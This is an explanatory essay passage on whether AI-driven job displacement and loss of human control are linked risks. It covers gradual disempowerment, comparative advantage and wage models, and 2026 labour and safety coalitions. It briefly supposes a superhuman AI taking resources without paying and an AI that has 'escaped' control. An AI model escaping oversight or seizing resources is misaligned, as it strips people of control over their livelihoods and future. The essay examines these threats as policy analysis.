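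Governments also depend on people, because they need taxes from their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to educate those citizens, and they need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its money from a source such as oil and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without bargaining with taxpayers. AI could make a government even less dependent on its citizens than oil does, because it could also do the policing.

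They distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, and only the absolute kind leads towards extinction. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of wealth and little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and power.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but there are counterexamples. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. People can evidently keep some power after they stop being useful, at least where institutions are already strong. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and police, and workers have a reason to support pensions because they expect to grow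 old themselves. Every government so far has needed at least some of its people, so history is a poor guide to how a government that needed none of them would behave.

Jess Whittlestone's *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* applies the argument to employment policy. It starts with Senator Blumenthal misreading Altman's warning about extinction as a warning about jobs. People online mocked the senator, but Whittlestone thinks the two threats may be more closely related than they sound. If AI replaces almost all human work, people may have too little power to control the resources they need to survive.

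She acknowledges that this requires AI to become better at most mental work, employers to automate most valuable jobs, and people to lose even high-level control over AI in the economy. She considers these assumptions debatable but reasonable. She also suspects that people who worry about extreme risks neglect job loss because they see it as someone else's subject. A few of them have started to include it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart in which AI displaces workers, who can then no longer afford basic necessities. The flowchart sets out the hypothesis clearly but is not evidence for it.

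### Would people still have jobs?

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists an old reason to doubt that better machines would leave people without work. A worker who is worse than a machine at everything can still be worth employing, because the machine may be more useful doing something else. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), an essay on Smith's economics blog, applies this principle to AI.

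In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. Suppose she would produce $20 as an engineer. If the AI sees the patient and she does the engineering, the total is $1,020. If they swap, it is $2,200. So she should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better than her at medicine.

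This argument works only if computing power is scarce, since with enough of it AI could do both jobs. Smith replies that it will always be scarce in the sense that employing AI as a doctor means giving up some other use of it. The more AI there is, the richer society becomes and the more uses it finds for AI. That is a good reason to expect computing power to have a price, but not to expect the price to be high.

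The price limits what the doctor can earn. Suppose companies build so many data centres that an hour of the AI doctor costs $50. An hour of her work is worth a fifth as much to a patient as an hour of the AI's, so nobody will pay her more than $10. If food and rent cost her $15 for every hour she works, she has a job but cannot live on it. The same thing could happen if her pay stayed at $200 an hour but competition for land and energy pushed her living costs to $250. The principle of comparative advantage still holds in both cases.

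Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this objection with a standard model of the economy. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones, so adding AI systems is like adding workers. The model is

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker.

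Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 16% of their old level, because so many workers share the same factories and land. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages still fall to 63%, because the amount of land is fixed. Productivity would then have to rise by about 58% to return wages to their old level.

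Whether wages fall therefore depends on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for the shortage of land and other fixed resources. Barnett thinks it may for many years, but not forever, because technology must eventually reach physical limits. His own guess, which does not come from the model, is that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below the cost of survival within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on other income.

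Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages in *We Won’t be Missed*. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, which might include producing energy and advancing science. Some other work, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, may stay with people because automating it is a poor use of computing power. According to Fortune’s (2026) summary of his view, most jobs are not important enough to automate. Wages can't rise above what it would cost to replace people with computers, but on average they end up higher than before AGI.

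Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly because Restrepo assumes that computing power, and the energy to run it, can grow without limit. His model has no fixed supply of land to push wages down. This simplification may be reasonable for a few decades, but it is strange for the very long run.

Even in his model, human work becomes almost irrelevant to the economy. He cites estimates that a brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in a trillion trillion of all computation, and labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. People would earn more than they do today, but nearly all income would go to the owners of the computers. This is very close to relative disempowerment, since comparative advantage can protect people's wages but not their influence.

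People could also lose good wages while they were still better than AI at their work. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which human workers keep their superior skills, but AI systems become better at coordinating with one another. Adding people to a large company brings in skill but makes coordination harder. Once AI coordinates well enough, large companies without human staff can undercut those that employ people and drive them out of business. Wages fall to whatever people could get elsewhere. Comparative advantage protects workers much less if the coordination difficulties of employing them outweigh what they contribute.

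Smith accepts that people could end up like horses. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after cars arrived. But they needed stables on valuable city land and a lot of human attention, and their owners found better uses for both. He thinks people are safer, because governments would probably stop AI companies from taking so much energy that people starved. He also expects the difficulty of making chips to limit AI before energy does. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs for everyone were possible, not guaranteed.

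### One without the other

Some of the people most afraid of extinction reject the link with unemployment. Comparative advantage is a theory of trade, but they expect a superhuman AI to take what it wants without paying. In their view, such an AI would be dangerous even if people were excellent workers, and they would call the result conquest rather than job loss.

Extinction could also come before mass unemployment, as Karnofsky suggested. If AI replaced America's roughly three million truck drivers, many could still care for the elderly or do intricate work with their hands. AI would need very good robots and people's trust to compete with them in those jobs, but it might need neither robots nor trust to do scientific research. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts may have imagined something similar when they expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every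 occupation. If so, high employment would not be evidence that people were still in control.

Everyone could also lose their jobs without anyone dying. If AI did every job but stayed under human control, people could live on investments and government payments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people have other sources of income. All three work at Mechanize, a company trying to automate labour, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But people without savings would depend entirely on what the government or the owners of AI chose to give them.

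If the owners shared nothing, a few people would command large numbers of obedient machines while everyone else became poor. Humanity would survive, since the owners would at least keep themselves and their families alive. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether control of the future by a handful of people still counts as control by humanity.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the gradual disempowerment argument leaves out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but none in which people notice and push back. He compares new technology to an open door, an image from a book on the history of war, because people still decide whether to go through it. He expects strikes, political movements and countries that choose different paths, and thinks fear of advanced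 AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could make protest ineffective. If they are right, strikes and other resistance are most likely to work early, while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers.

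### Why the remedies differ

The usual remedies for unemployment do little to keep AI under control. Retraining helps only if there are jobs that people can do for a decent wage, and income support replaces a lost salary but would not stop an AI that had escaped. Technical safety research, in turn, does little to protect jobs, because an employer can use an AI that follows instructions perfectly to replace an employee.

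Income support could even weaken people's control. A government funded by taxes on its citizens depends on them. If it instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, which would itself be under pressure to neglect people. A government that needed AI profits to pay its citizens would also be reluctant to slow AI down.

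Whittlestone similarly argues that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would give people money within the present system but not power. She suggests considering whether some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure should stay with people even if AI could do them better. Such a rule might keep human judges and generals, but it would save very few of the jobs most people worry about.

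She also supports a proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to measure AI's share of the economy. They also suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes. These figures would help people detect a loss of influence before it was complete, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

Limiting data centres is one of the few measures that might help with both problems. In the doctor's case, scarce computing power keeps her wage up, and slower growth would give safety researchers more time. Smith now favours some restriction to protect land and energy for human use, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. A cap would also delay the benefits of AI, and if only one country imposed it, companies could build elsewhere.

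### Have the campaigns joined forces?

On 4 March 2026, a coalition of unions, churches, political campaigners and AI researchers published a joint declaration on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, helped coordinate it. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the supporters. Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader, who disagree on most issues, both endorsed the declaration, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

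*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) treats lost work and lost control as parts of the same process. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles", which concentrates power in unaccountable institutions and their machines. This is essentially the gradual disempowerment argument without the economics. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute's board, also used the phrase "race to replace", according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

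A group this varied could agree on principles more easily than on laws. Hardin's examples from the declaration's 33 principles are a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in some cases. None of these would replace lost wages. In the campaign's polling, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but few people would be likely to say it shouldn't.

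Labour groups organised their own appeal that spring for federal rules to protect workers from discrimination, loss of privacy and economic insecurity. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign on AI safety, signed it alongside the unions and a ministry of the United Church of Christ. The Future of Life Institute signed after it had gone to Congress.

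The letter mentions neither extinction nor loss of control over AI, so the safety groups were supporting labour's demands rather than persuading labour to adopt theirs. They may have done so out of conviction, but they also had practical reasons. In the 2025 tests, messages about jobs had been much more persuasive than messages about extinction. Both groups also wanted to protect state AI laws. The signatories objected to a December 2025 order from Trump that tried to stop states from regulating AI, and a federal ban on state AI laws could remove safety rules as well as protections for workers.

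Some politicians have taken up both causes, though usually in separate bills. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed government testing of advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Less than two months later, Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI. In California that autumn, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, but two weeks later he vetoed a union-backed bill to stop employers from letting software decide whom to fire.

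Unions and safety groups also want different things from AI companies. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, has its own AI programme, which aims for good union jobs and strong workers' rights. Its technology institute endorsed the March declaration, but the federation presents technological progress and human dignity as able to advance together. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers to use AI. A union that wants its members to benefit from AI has good reasons to make such a deal, but it is an awkward partner for people who want to stop the next generation of systems.

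A cap on data centres would probably divide them further. It might protect office workers' wages and give safety researchers more time, but construction unions have often supported new data centres because their members build them.
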